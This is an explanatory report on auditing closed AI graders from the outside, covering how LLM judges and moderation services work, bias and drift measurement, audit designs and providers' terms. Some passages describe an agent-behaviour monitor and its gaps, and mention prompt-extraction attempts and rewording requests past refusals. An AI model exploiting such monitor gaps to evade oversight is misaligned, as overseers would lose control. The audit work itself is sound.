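# Auditing closed AI graders from the outside

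## What a closed grader is and what an outsider can see

A grader is an AI model that scores or ranks text or behaviour, or marks it as a pass or fail. Organisations use graders to compare chatbots, filter what people post, mark essays and check the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Many graders are closed, meaning that the provider (the company that runs the grader) keeps the model on its own servers and offers paid or free access to it through an interface. Outsiders can send it text and read its verdict, but they cannot inspect the model, read all of its instructions or see what the provider changes.

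An outside audit tries to establish how well a closed grader works by examining its verdicts. The auditor has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data or any hidden instructions. The grader is usually one step in an oversight pipeline, a series of steps that checks the output of an AI system or a person and acts on the result. The deployer, the organisation that builds the grader into its own pipeline, is often a different company from the provider, and the people whose work goes through the pipeline may have no contract with either.

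### How a language-model grader works

Most recent graders are general-purpose language models instructed to judge, a setup researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* describes how it works. The deployer picks a model, writes an instruction that explains what earns each score, and sets the score range and passing threshold. Software then inserts the item to grade, often with a reference answer, and the model replies with a few reasoning steps and a number. In the guide's example, an exact match with the reference earns 1, a roughly similar meaning earns 0.5, anything else earns 0, and the passing threshold is 0.5.

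Software limits that number to the allowed range and enters a 0 if the reply contains no number. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell whether a 0 means that the grader judged the answer worthless or that its reply was in the wrong format. Format failures can be common, at least in weaker models. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a study of models that judge program code, found that one general-purpose Qwen model gave its verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs.

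OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the graders in its hosted evaluation product. Deployers can still use the same design after that by putting the same parts into an ordinary request to any language model.

The marking instructions are often a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader applies one by one. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide to grading agents' work, recommends criteria that a reader could check, such as whether a file has a price column containing numbers, and warns that vague ones make grading noisy.

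The verdict comes in several formats. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* lists one type that sorts text into categories and returns pass or fail, and another that returns a number from 0 to 1. Comparison is the other common format. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested graders that read a question and two answers, then return "A", "B" or "tie" with their reasoning. In one variant, the graders also mark each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but they give the verdict separately, and it need not match the marks.

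The format of a grader's output determines how much an auditor can learn from each query. A pass doesn't show how close the item came to failing, so an auditor needs many more items to detect a small shift in a pass/fail grader than in one that gives scores. A comparison can rank two answers without showing whether either is good.

Older scoring services take no instructions from the deployer and give no explanation. Perspective API, Google's service for rating how toxic a comment is, takes a text and returns a number for each attribute the deployer asks about. Google decides what each number measures, and the deployer picks a cut-off. OpenAI's moderation service works in a similar way, although it runs on a newer model, GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. It returns only a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories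 of harm. When a deployer submits an image alone, the service returns a 0 for every category that covers only text, so a 0 can mean that the model did not check for that harm.

Outsiders can audit the older form, the fixed scoring service, more easily in one respect. Every customer uses the same model to answer the same question, so an auditor with an account can query much the same grader that deployers use. A language-model grader depends as much on the deployer's instructions as on the model, so an auditor who rents the same model without those instructions is testing a different grader.

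### What hangs on the verdict

In benchmark grading, the grader's verdicts determine how models rank. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two public tests of chatbots, use language models to judge open-ended answers because human judges are slow and expensive. The practice spread after the MT-Bench researchers reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Soumik warns that differences in formatting alone may distort the rankings.

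Content moderation affects people more directly. OpenAI suggests that deployers use its scores to filter content, send a request for review or act against the accounts of users who keep submitting flagged material. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, lists Grammarly and the voice company ElevenLabs among the deployers. OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block, so a score that gets a post deleted on one site may have no effect on another.

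Graders also determine when an AI agent may stop. In Anthropic's system, the deployer describes a task and supplies a rubric, and a separate grader checks the finished work without seeing how the agent produced it. If the grader returns "satisfied", the agent stops. If it returns "needs revision", the agent gets the feedback and tries again, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. Grading too leniently lets flawed work through, while grading too harshly wastes money on needless revisions.

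The stakes can be even higher in software development. Zhao and colleagues describe pipelines in which a model ranks candidate fixes before anyone runs them, then decides whether to accept one for merging or call in a human reviewer.

Some graders assess behaviour instead of finished work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that monitors what agents do through OpenAI's interface and, for some kinds of request, can block a conversation from continuing. OpenAI cautions that the system can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity. If it blocks a conversation by mistake, OpenAI offers no general way to resume it. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts.

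### What an outsider can observe, and what stays hidden

Whoever sends the request always sees the verdict and often some text explaining it. How much else they see depends on the interface.

Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to word fragments. These let an auditor distinguish a grader that gives "fail" a probability of 51% from one that gives it 99%, even though both print the same word. Access to log probabilities has been shrinking. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for them whenever a model's reasoning is on, and reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The same rule applies to the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is.

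An audit method that depends on log probabilities can stop working overnight if the provider withdraws them. Google went from offering them to withholding them within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented log probabilities as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Later, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newest models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users described requests that had worked until that day and then produced an error.

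An outsider can also see metadata. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, a response includes an identifier, a time, the model's name, counts of tokens (word fragments) and the class of service that handled the request. OpenAI has deprecated another field, the "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the model that let developers notice changes. Anthropic's rubric grader returns times, token counts and an explanation, but the sample result in Anthropic's guide has no field for the grading model's name, and the guide describes the grader's internal reasoning as "opaque".

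An outsider can also see price and delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, grading 10,000 items once, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would cost about $750, so a university group could afford a sizeable audit. Delay is weaker evidence because a slower reply may come from longer reasoning or just from a busy server.

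An outsider cannot see the weights, the training data, any instructions the provider or deployer adds to the request, or the deployer's thresholds. Some of the provider's thresholds are hidden too. A user on OpenAI's forum points out in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* that OpenAI does not publish the scores at which its moderation service flags content, and that the cut-off is not simply 0.5.

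Updates are harder to classify, because providers disclose some of them. Much depends on whether the request names a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model version that the provider identifies by a date or number and says is fixed. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. Google switches the model behind its "latest" aliases with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email, which is of little use to someone whose post or essay is being graded. According to a copy of Google's change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026), the alias gemini-flash-latest began to point to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. A deployer whose grader used that alias got a new grader that day without changing any code.

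A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but may change the software around them, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word, and it says these changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Snapshots are also temporary. OpenAI will retire its o3 snapshot on 11 December 2026 and several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027.

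### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs AI agents that handle refunds and account changes for its customers. The agents produce 10,000 transcripts a month. A closed grader checks each transcript against a rubric and marks it pass or fail. Human reviewers read only the fails. In a typical month, the grader fails 500 transcripts. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 break the company's rules and the grader catches 240 of them. The reviewers then also receive 260 transcripts that break no rules, and nobody reads the other 60 that do.

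A reviewer in this pipeline will correct a wrongful fail within minutes, but a wrongful pass stays uncorrected because nobody reviews the passes.

### Error, noise, bias and drift

An error is a single verdict that is wrong by some agreed standard. For example, an agent refunds the wrong customer, and the grader passes the transcript. To identify the error, an auditor must compare the verdict with the standard, which in practice is a rule or a careful human judgement.

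Noise is variation in a grader's verdicts on identical requests. For example, an auditor might send the same transcript ten times and get seven passes and three fails. Zhao and colleagues treat such repeat runs as a separate test, since verdicts on the same code can differ under the same rubric and prompt. The amount of variation is the noise floor, and an auditor can claim to have found another effect only if it exceeds that floor. Low noise doesn't prove that a grader is good, because a grader that wrongly passes the wrongful refund all ten times is also consistent.

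Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something that should not matter to the score. Suppose the auditor copies 100 transcripts and changes only the agent's closing summary, putting it in bullet points. If the grader fails 12 of the plain versions and 5 of the bulleted ones, and regrading identical transcripts does not produce gaps that large, the bullet points are making the grader pass more transcripts.

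Formatting affects graders' verdicts in comparisons of chatbot answers. Soumik gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the plain version from the share for the formatted one. A grader unaffected by formatting would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 and GPT-4o only +0.10. Readers might also find formatted text better, in which case preferring it would be good judgement rather than bias, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This is a small check, but the gap is wide for most of the models.

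Some systematic shifts are unrelated to presentation. Severity is a grader's tendency to score consistently lower or higher than a reference, and self-preference is its tendency to favour its own or its maker's models.

Drift is a change over time in the verdicts given to the same inputs, beyond the noise floor. Suppose the auditor keeps a fixed set of 200 transcripts. The grader fails 10 of them in March and 24 in June, while repeat runs on a single day differ by two or three. Since the transcripts are the same, either the grader or something around it has changed. If the company had instead seen its monthly fails rise from 500 to 700, it could not have told whether the grader had drifted or the agents had got worse.

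When a grader fails a harmless conversation, the customer cannot tell from that one case whether the cause was random variation, bias against the customer's dialect or a recent update to the grader.

### Why the provider's or deployer's own checks may not settle the matter

Insiders can see far more than any auditor, and some check their graders carefully. OpenAI advises anyone who builds a grader to collect answers that human experts have already marked and confirm that the grader ranks them in the same order. Providers also publish results. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version of its moderation model. The company made examples from templates by filling a blank with a demographic group to produce a hateful sample, or with a random object, such as a black blanket, to produce a safe one. OpenAI reports that this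 data reduced bias to some degree. The model's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding hateful texts without flagging harmless ones.

That is useful evidence about the model on OpenAI's test data, but it does not show how the service treats a particular forum's users at the cut-off that forum has picked. The provider may not know the deployer's rubric and thresholds, and the deployer does not know what the provider changed last month. Both can therefore check their own parts in good faith without anyone testing the combination.

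Overall agreement with human reviewers, the usual headline figure, can also make a poor grader look good. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warned of this in its October 2026 guidance on auditing language-model judges. When most items in a test set are fine, a lenient grader looks accurate even though it misses the bad ones. The invented company's grader grades 9,680 of 10,000 transcripts correctly, or 96.8%. A grader that passed every transcript would be correct on about 9,700 without catching any of the bad ones.

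The company would not find the problem in its routine records either. Its reviewers see the 500 fails, so they can count the 260 false alarms, but they never see the 60 misses unless someone pays to have a sample of the passes reviewed. The company has little reason to pay for this, because false alarms cost it reviewers' wages every month, while the harm from a miss may fall on a customer who never learns that a grader was involved. If the company tunes the grader on the complaints it hears, the grader will become more lenient and the company's own figures will improve.

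## Choosing an audit design: lessons from online platforms

If neither the provider nor the deployer looks for a grader's wrongful passes, an outsider may have to, and must first decide how to collect verdicts. Researchers who study search engines and social networks faced the same decision years earlier. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe five ways to audit a platform: reading its code, surveying its users, sending it automated queries (which they call scraping), creating fake accounts, or recruiting people to use it in assigned ways. With most of these, the auditor gives up either some control over the inputs or some closeness to the system people actually face.

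### Origins in paired testing

Sandvig and colleagues were inspired by paired testing, a way of detecting discrimination in housing and hiring. Two testers who differ in race but present the same income and requirements ask the same landlord about the same flat, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them. Sandvig and colleagues credit the method to US government economists in the 1970s, but *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces it to a civil rights committee in East Manhattan. In 1953 and 1954, the committee sent a Black tester and then a white tester to each of 27 property firms, and found discrimination at 22 of them. According to *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015), the first national study came in 1977, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

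Two people never match exactly, though. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, report that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized the method, arguing that researchers could not show that their testers were equivalent in everything but race. Other critics worried that testers who knew a study's purpose might behave in ways that produced the expected result. British researchers had already avoided both problems in 1969 by sending employers matched written applications. They could alternate the letters between the two groups, so that a letter's style couldn't explain the result, and publish the letters for others to check.

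Oh and Yinger point out that written tests of landlords cover only the first reply to an inquiry. A grader's decision is usually based only on the text, so a written test can cover the entire decision.

Housing researchers also found a way to measure chance differences in treatment. In a small part of the 2000 national study, they sent three testers to the same agent, two of one race and one of another. Race could not explain any difference in how the agent treated the two testers of the same race. Turner and James report that chance seemed to account for most, if not all, of the cases in which an agent favoured the minority tester. An auditor can run the same check on a grader by submitting an identical text twice.

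Most housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across a whole market, so researchers sampled advertisements at random. An audit of a grader usually concerns one company, so the auditor has to sample inputs instead. A bias that appears when the grader scores 200 essays by university students may not appear when it scores essays by schoolchildren.

### What each design becomes for a grader

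A code audit of a language-model grader would cover its weights, instructions, rubric and thresholds, and the software that connects them. Reading these can prove that a rule exists, such as a deduction for informal English, but it rarely shows how the model applies the rule. Even ordinary code can be hard to interpret. Sandvig and colleagues describe expert programmers disagreeing in public about what a published piece of Reddit's ranking code did.

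Outsiders can establish even less from a partial release. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the roughly 615,000 lines of code that the social network X published for its recommendation system. They found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. For example, X uses its own language model, Grok, to label posts for moderation and ranking. Readers of the code can see where the system calls Grok and what kinds of labels it returns, but X withheld the prompts and weights. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

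Code audits are rare. A review of 176 audit studies, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found only one that inspected source code. The main difficulty is getting the owner's cooperation or a legal order. But if a deployer discloses just its rubric and threshold, an auditor can run a much more realistic query test.

A user survey collects verdicts from people whose work the grader has already assessed, such as writers whose posts disappeared or students with machine-marked essays. These verdicts come from the real pipeline and can show a pattern among the participants, but not its cause. If one group's essays get lower marks, for example, those essays may also differ in length or topic. Saved verdicts are better evidence than recollections because memory is unreliable. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a design for community-run evaluation of language models, combines people's real exchanges with their accounts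 of what they wanted and whether they got it.

Choosing participants is the harder problem. According to *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), a large and diverse sample is costly and difficult to recruit, and people who feel wronged have more reason to volunteer than people whose posts went through. A survey is also impossible where nobody sees the verdict. The customers of the invented refund company don't know that a grader reads their transcripts, so they have nothing to report.

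Automated queries suit graders better than they suited the platforms of 2014. A scraping audit, as Sandvig and colleagues describe it, mostly collects what a platform already displays. Their example is a journalist who counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix. The researcher changes nothing, so causes are as hard to identify as in a survey. A grader accepts whatever text the auditor writes, so the auditor can run a true experiment by changing one feature at a time. Bekavac and Mayer cite Bandy's later list of audit designs, which includes the "carrier-puppet audit", where the auditor acts as a developer who might build the service into a product and so pass its biases on to that product's users.

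*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with five commercial moderation services and analysed more than five million queries. The services often treated identity words such as "black" as a sign of hate speech. They missed hateful posts that used coded language and flagged too many posts that argued against hate or reclaimed slurs. This is strong evidence about the services, but not about any one forum that uses them.

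Small numbers of queries are cheap, but grading five million items with a large language model such as GPT-6 Astra would cost about $375,000 if the items were as long as those in the earlier price example. Terms of service may also forbid the test.

An auditor can use fake accounts to submit texts through the deployer's own product, for example by posting matched comments on a forum. The test includes the deployer's instructions, its threshold and anything it infers from the account. It can show that the pipeline treats two inputs differently, but not which part causes the difference. If a forum removed a post because the account was new, the auditor might wrongly attribute the removal to the grader. The auditor often sees only whether a post stays up, not its score.

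This design takes more work than plain queries. The auditor has to build believable accounts and keep the deployer from detecting them, and the false material may waste human reviewers' time. Software agents can reduce the labour. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that run such accounts and let researchers vary a user's attributes and behaviour separately.

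Fake accounts don't work at all for auditing some pipelines. Suppose an auditor opens two accounts with the refund company and sends the same complaint from each, once in standard English and once in dialect. The auditor controls only the customer's side of each conversation, and the company's AI agent will probably word its two replies differently, so the grader will receive transcripts that differ in more than the dialect.

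Recruited users are real account holders who submit texts that the auditor assigns and send back the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because they expected fewer legal problems when a person does the typing. If the auditor assigns the texts at random, the results can support a causal claim about the real pipeline. However, the auditor has to pay or persuade many people to take part and cannot alter their account histories. The design also raises an ethical problem, because a participant who posts borderline material for an audit could lose their account.

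### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used the query design to audit three commercial services that classified the face in a photograph as male or female. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The products have changed since, but the method still applies to any classifier that outsiders can only query.

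Buolamwini and Gebru began by building a new test set. In two existing public sets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a service could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, which they chose for their range of skin colour and high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist gave each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types and the three darker ones. They then split each group by gender. The smallest of the four resulting subgroups, darker-skinned women, made up 21.3% of the set.

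They then calculated the share of each subgroup that each service misclassified:

| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7% does not show how error rates differed between groups, and splitting the results by skin type alone shows only part of the difference. Face++, for example, misclassified 16.5% of darker faces overall, but its error rate was 34.5% for darker women and 0.7% for darker men.

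Photo quality could also have explained the gap, because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were of consistent quality and whose skin types varied widely. The services still misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men. Some of these groups were small (only about 27 people were lighter-skinned women), but the pattern was close enough to that in the full set that photo quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

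Gender Shades compared error rates between groups of people who differed in much more than skin colour, so it was not a paired test. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that face shape or styles of gender presentation might have contributed to the errors. The study showed which groups the services misclassified most often, but not why. None of the services let customers adjust the threshold between "male" and "female", so the auditors could not tell whether another threshold would have spread the errors more evenly. Auditors have the same problem with a grader that returns only pass or fail.

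*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

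The contrast suggests that public naming pushed the companies to act, but does not prove it. Five companies are a small sample, they were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and without a 2017 measurement of Amazon or Kairos, an auditor cannot tell how much those two had improved. The photographs also came from public parliament websites, so a company could have rebuilt much of the test set and tuned its model to it. An auditor who plans to audit the same grader again has good reason to keep some inputs private.

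### What differs for a language-model grader

The services tested in Gender Shades took only a photograph as input. A language-model grader also needs a prompt, and an auditor who doesn't have the deployer's prompt can repeat the test under several plausible rubrics. If the grader gives lower scores to writing in a dialect under five differently worded rubrics, the auditor has reasonable evidence of bias in the model itself, apart from any deployer's instructions. If the gap appears under only one rubric, that rubric is the likelier cause.

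The correct score for an essay is also harder to establish. Buolamwini and Gebru could compare each classification with a recorded label, but whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5 is a matter of judgement. Controlled pairs avoid some of this difficulty because the auditor needs to know only that both versions of an essay deserve the same score.

A single model can serve thousands of pipelines, and a bias in it will affect some far more than others. Suppose a model scores posts for quality from 0 to 1, and its scores for posts in one dialect are 0.03 too low. A forum that removes everything below 0.50 will wrongly remove the dialect posts that should have scored between 0.50 and 0.53. That could be 400 posts a month, while another forum with a cut-off of 0.20 might wrongly remove only five.

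The deployer's configuration can therefore matter more than the base model. For example, in response to Gender Shades, IBM ran its own version of the test on its updated service and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the classifications that its service made with more than 99% confidence. A customer who accepted every label would have seen many more errors than one who applied IBM's cut-off.

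An auditor who has the deployer's prompt can try to separate its influence from the model's by grading the same controlled pairs with the deployer's model and a second model, using both the deployer's prompt and a neutral one with each. If the gap appears with the deployer's prompt on both models, the prompt is probably the main cause. If it appears with the deployer's model under both prompts, the cause is probably the model. A gap in only one of the four combinations suggests an interaction between prompt and model that tests of other pipelines would miss.

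More queries may help auditors more than the extra model access they often ask for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates audits that vary in how much of a model's interior the auditor can see, how many queries they can make and how large a model they can train to analyse the answers. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the interior when estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. The fairness simulations used small classifiers with only five input features, so the query counts won't transfer to language-model graders. The results still suggest that an auditor with a modest budget can test for bias but will struggle to show that a provider gives auditors different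 answers from everyone else.

To show that a grader has changed, an auditor needs results from before and after the change, so an auditor who starts after the suspected change has nothing to compare. The auditor also needs to record exactly which model answered. Soumik reached GPT-4o and two Gemini models through aliases between April and June 2025, so if someone repeats the study and gets different verdicts, the cause could be a change of model or a flaw in the original work.

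The table gives a workable design for each claim. The claim about a pipeline has two rows because what the auditor can do depends on whether the deployer helps.

| Claim | Design | Access | Cooperation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model is biased | Automated queries with controlled pairs, repeated under several rubrics | An account on the provider's interface and, if possible, a named snapshot | None beyond permission to run the queries | Whether any particular pipeline is biased |
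| This pipeline is biased, and the deployer will help | Controlled pairs sent through a copy of the pipeline | The deployer's prompt, rubric, model name, settings and threshold | The deployer's | Whether the copy matches the live system |
| This pipeline is biased, and the deployer won't help | Recruited users or fake accounts that submit controlled pairs, with a user survey to suggest what to test | Ordinary user accounts and outcomes that users can see | Recruited users' consent | Which part of the pipeline causes the gap |
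| The grader has changed | Automated queries that send the same anchor set on a schedule | An account on the provider's interface and results from before the change | None, though the provider's change log helps | Why it changed, and whether a given pipeline changed with it |

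## What the provider's terms and the law allow

An auditor who wants to query a closed grader needs an account, and opening one means accepting the provider's terms of service, which are a contract. An auditor who breaks them can lose the account and sometimes money, but hasn't automatically broken the law. Separate laws on computer access and copyright apply even to people who never accepted the terms.

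### Three providers' contracts

OpenAI sells its models to developers under a services agreement. The version in force took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October. An earlier version, from May 2025, lists what customers may not do, including reverse engineering. A copy that a government reseller stored in May 2026 has the same ban. An auditor should check the other clauses in the May 2025 version against the version in force, because small changes of wording can matter.

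Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, cover developers and businesses.

Google sells Gemini models through two routes with separate contracts. Developers who use the Gemini API, Google's programming interface for those models, accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and general API terms that Google (2021) last changed five years ago. Customers of Google Cloud, the company's business platform, accept that platform's service terms and acceptable use policy instead.

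| Subject | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Customers may not "Reverse Engineer any aspect of the Services" | Customers may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Gemini API users may not "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services" |
| Data extraction | Only "as permitted through the Services" | Not among the listed use restrictions | General API terms: no scraping or building databases of returned content without permission from the content's owner or the law |
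| Competing models | No use of output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, except under a "Permitted Exception" | No access "to build a competing product or service" | No use of the Gemini API "to develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Accounts | No sharing of logins between users, and no buying, selling or transferring of access keys | The customer answers for all activity under its account and may not resell access without approval | General API terms: users may not "misrepresent or mask" their identity or get around usage limits |
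| Publishing benchmarks | Not among the listed restrictions | Not among the listed restrictions | Google Cloud: allowed, on conditions |

None of these companies wrote its terms with auditors in mind, so most of the work lies in applying general clauses to particular acts.

### Sending controlled pairs

Sending controlled pairs is the easiest part of an audit to defend, because providers sell the service of taking in text and returning a verdict. The main doubt is whether an audit counts as reverse engineering. OpenAI's *Business Terms* from 2023, since replaced, spelled out that customers could not decompile the service, engage in "model extraction or stealing attacks" or otherwise try to discover its underlying components. An auditor who puts an agent's closing summary into bullet points and counts the extra passes learns how the grader behaves without recovering any part of it. Trying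 to make the grader reveal its hidden instructions would come much closer to reverse engineering, and a systematic search for the score at which OpenAI's moderation service flags a text might too.

Google Cloud customers have more reason to worry. Google's acceptable use policy forbids testing its services "in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the customer's agreement expressly permits it, and a bias is surely a limitation. The service terms may give that permission, because they allow customers to run benchmark tests. But they don't define a benchmark test, so an auditor can't be certain that a test for dialect bias counts as one.

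The permission also covers only the customer, which is not allowed to let a third party run the tests. If the refund company's grader runs on Google Cloud, for example, the company may break its contract with Google by letting an outside auditor work through its account. It is safer to give the auditor the prompt, rubric and settings, so that the auditor can open a separate account and run the tests as a customer.

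Some audits need offensive test material. OpenAI and Google both forbid customers from bypassing safety measures. Sending a hateful post to a moderation service doesn't bypass them, since the service exists to score such posts. It is harder to defend rewording a request until a general-purpose model stops refusing to grade the post.

Auditors should also avoid Google's free tier. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google uses what people submit through the unpaid Gemini API to develop its products, and human reviewers may read it. A private anchor set sent that way could end up in the next model's training data, which would make the set unreliable for measuring drift. Google doesn't use paid customers' prompts to improve its products.

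### Releasing the scored data

Ownership of the output is seldom an obstacle to an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic assign the output to the customer, although Anthropic does so only if the customer has complied with its terms. In its additional terms, Google claims no ownership of what Gemini generates. This probably overrides the ban on building databases in Google's older general terms, because the additional terms prevail in a conflict, but Google hasn't said so in the terms.

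Google Cloud customers who publish a benchmark must include "all necessary information to replicate the Tests" and must let Google benchmark their own public products. The second condition is a small burden for a university, but the first is awkward for auditors who want to keep some inputs private. Auditors could draw two sets of texts from the same source, publish one set with its results, and keep the other unpublished for later rounds.

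*DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes an earlier version of the clause that also required customers to get Google's written consent to publish. Software buyers call this kind of restriction a DeWitt clause after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose benchmark results displeased Oracle in the 1980s.

Experimental models can come with much stricter terms. Under Google's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS*, as they stood on 20 November 2026, customers may not disclose a preview model's output to a third party without written permission. Google exempts paid preview products and a list of named models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them on its main AI platform. An auditor who tests an unlisted free preview could therefore be barred from sharing any of its verdicts without that permission.

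Released data can also help someone else break the rules. An audit file of 50,000 texts with a grader's scores can be used to train an imitation of that grader. Anthropic bars customers from supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing product. An auditor can reduce this risk by attaching a licence that forbids such training, or by releasing the scores with only enough texts to check the analysis and giving researchers the rest on request.

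OpenAI's terms also bar either party from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. It would be strange to treat naming the tested model as a breach, but an auditor should avoid wording that suggests a partnership.

### Training an open copy of the grader

Some auditors may want to train their own model to reproduce a grader's scores. With a copy, they could run unlimited tests, look inside the model and let others do the same after the provider withdraws the original. Training a copy conflicts with the contracts more clearly than anything else an auditor might consider. Anthropic forbids customers to duplicate its services, and Google forbids them to replicate any component. A free grader that does the same job as a paid one is also arguably a competitor.

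OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed customers to use output to train models that mainly categorize or classify data, provided that they did not distribute or sell those models. A university could have trained a private imitation of a pass/fail grader for its own analysis, but it could not have published the weights. The May 2025 agreement replaced this passage with the defined term "Permitted Exception", so an auditor needs to read the current definition before training anything.

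Simpler statistical models are probably safe. An equation that predicts scores from an essay's length and number of headings describes the grader's behaviour, and nobody would buy it as a substitute for the grader. This defence weakens as a model reproduces the grader's verdicts more closely. If an audit needs a full copy, the auditor should ask for written permission, which Anthropic's terms mention as an option for competing products.

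### Using several accounts

An auditor may want more than one account to get around a limit on requests, to let colleagues work separately, or to check whether the provider gives a known auditor the same verdicts as everyone else. Using extra accounts to get around a limit breaks the rules. OpenAI forbids customers from configuring its services to avoid usage limits, and Google requires customers to get its consent before exceeding its limits.

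Colleagues can work separately if each has a login in their own name, but they may not share a login. A company may not lend an auditor its API key, because OpenAI forbids transferring keys to or from a third party.

Checking for special treatment is harder, because the obvious method is to sign up under a false name. Google's terms forbid this, and Anthropic can ask customers for information that verifies their identity and use. Several institutions could instead send the same pairs through accounts under their own names and compare the results. If an audit group's verdicts differ from those of an ordinary business customer by more than the noise floor, the provider should explain the difference. The comparison will miss special treatment that covers all the participants, so it works best when some of them have no public connection with auditing.

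Fake accounts on a deployer's product fall under the deployer's terms instead. A forum may ban the accounts even if the company that sells it the grader doesn't object to the test.

### How far the terms restrict research

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They sorted every clause they found into categories and considered how each might affect researchers. All five companies prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence, harm to children and abuse of the platform, but their terms differed greatly in detail. Anthropic's were the most extensive. Google's were broad and scattered across several documents, so users could struggle to tell which ones applied to them.

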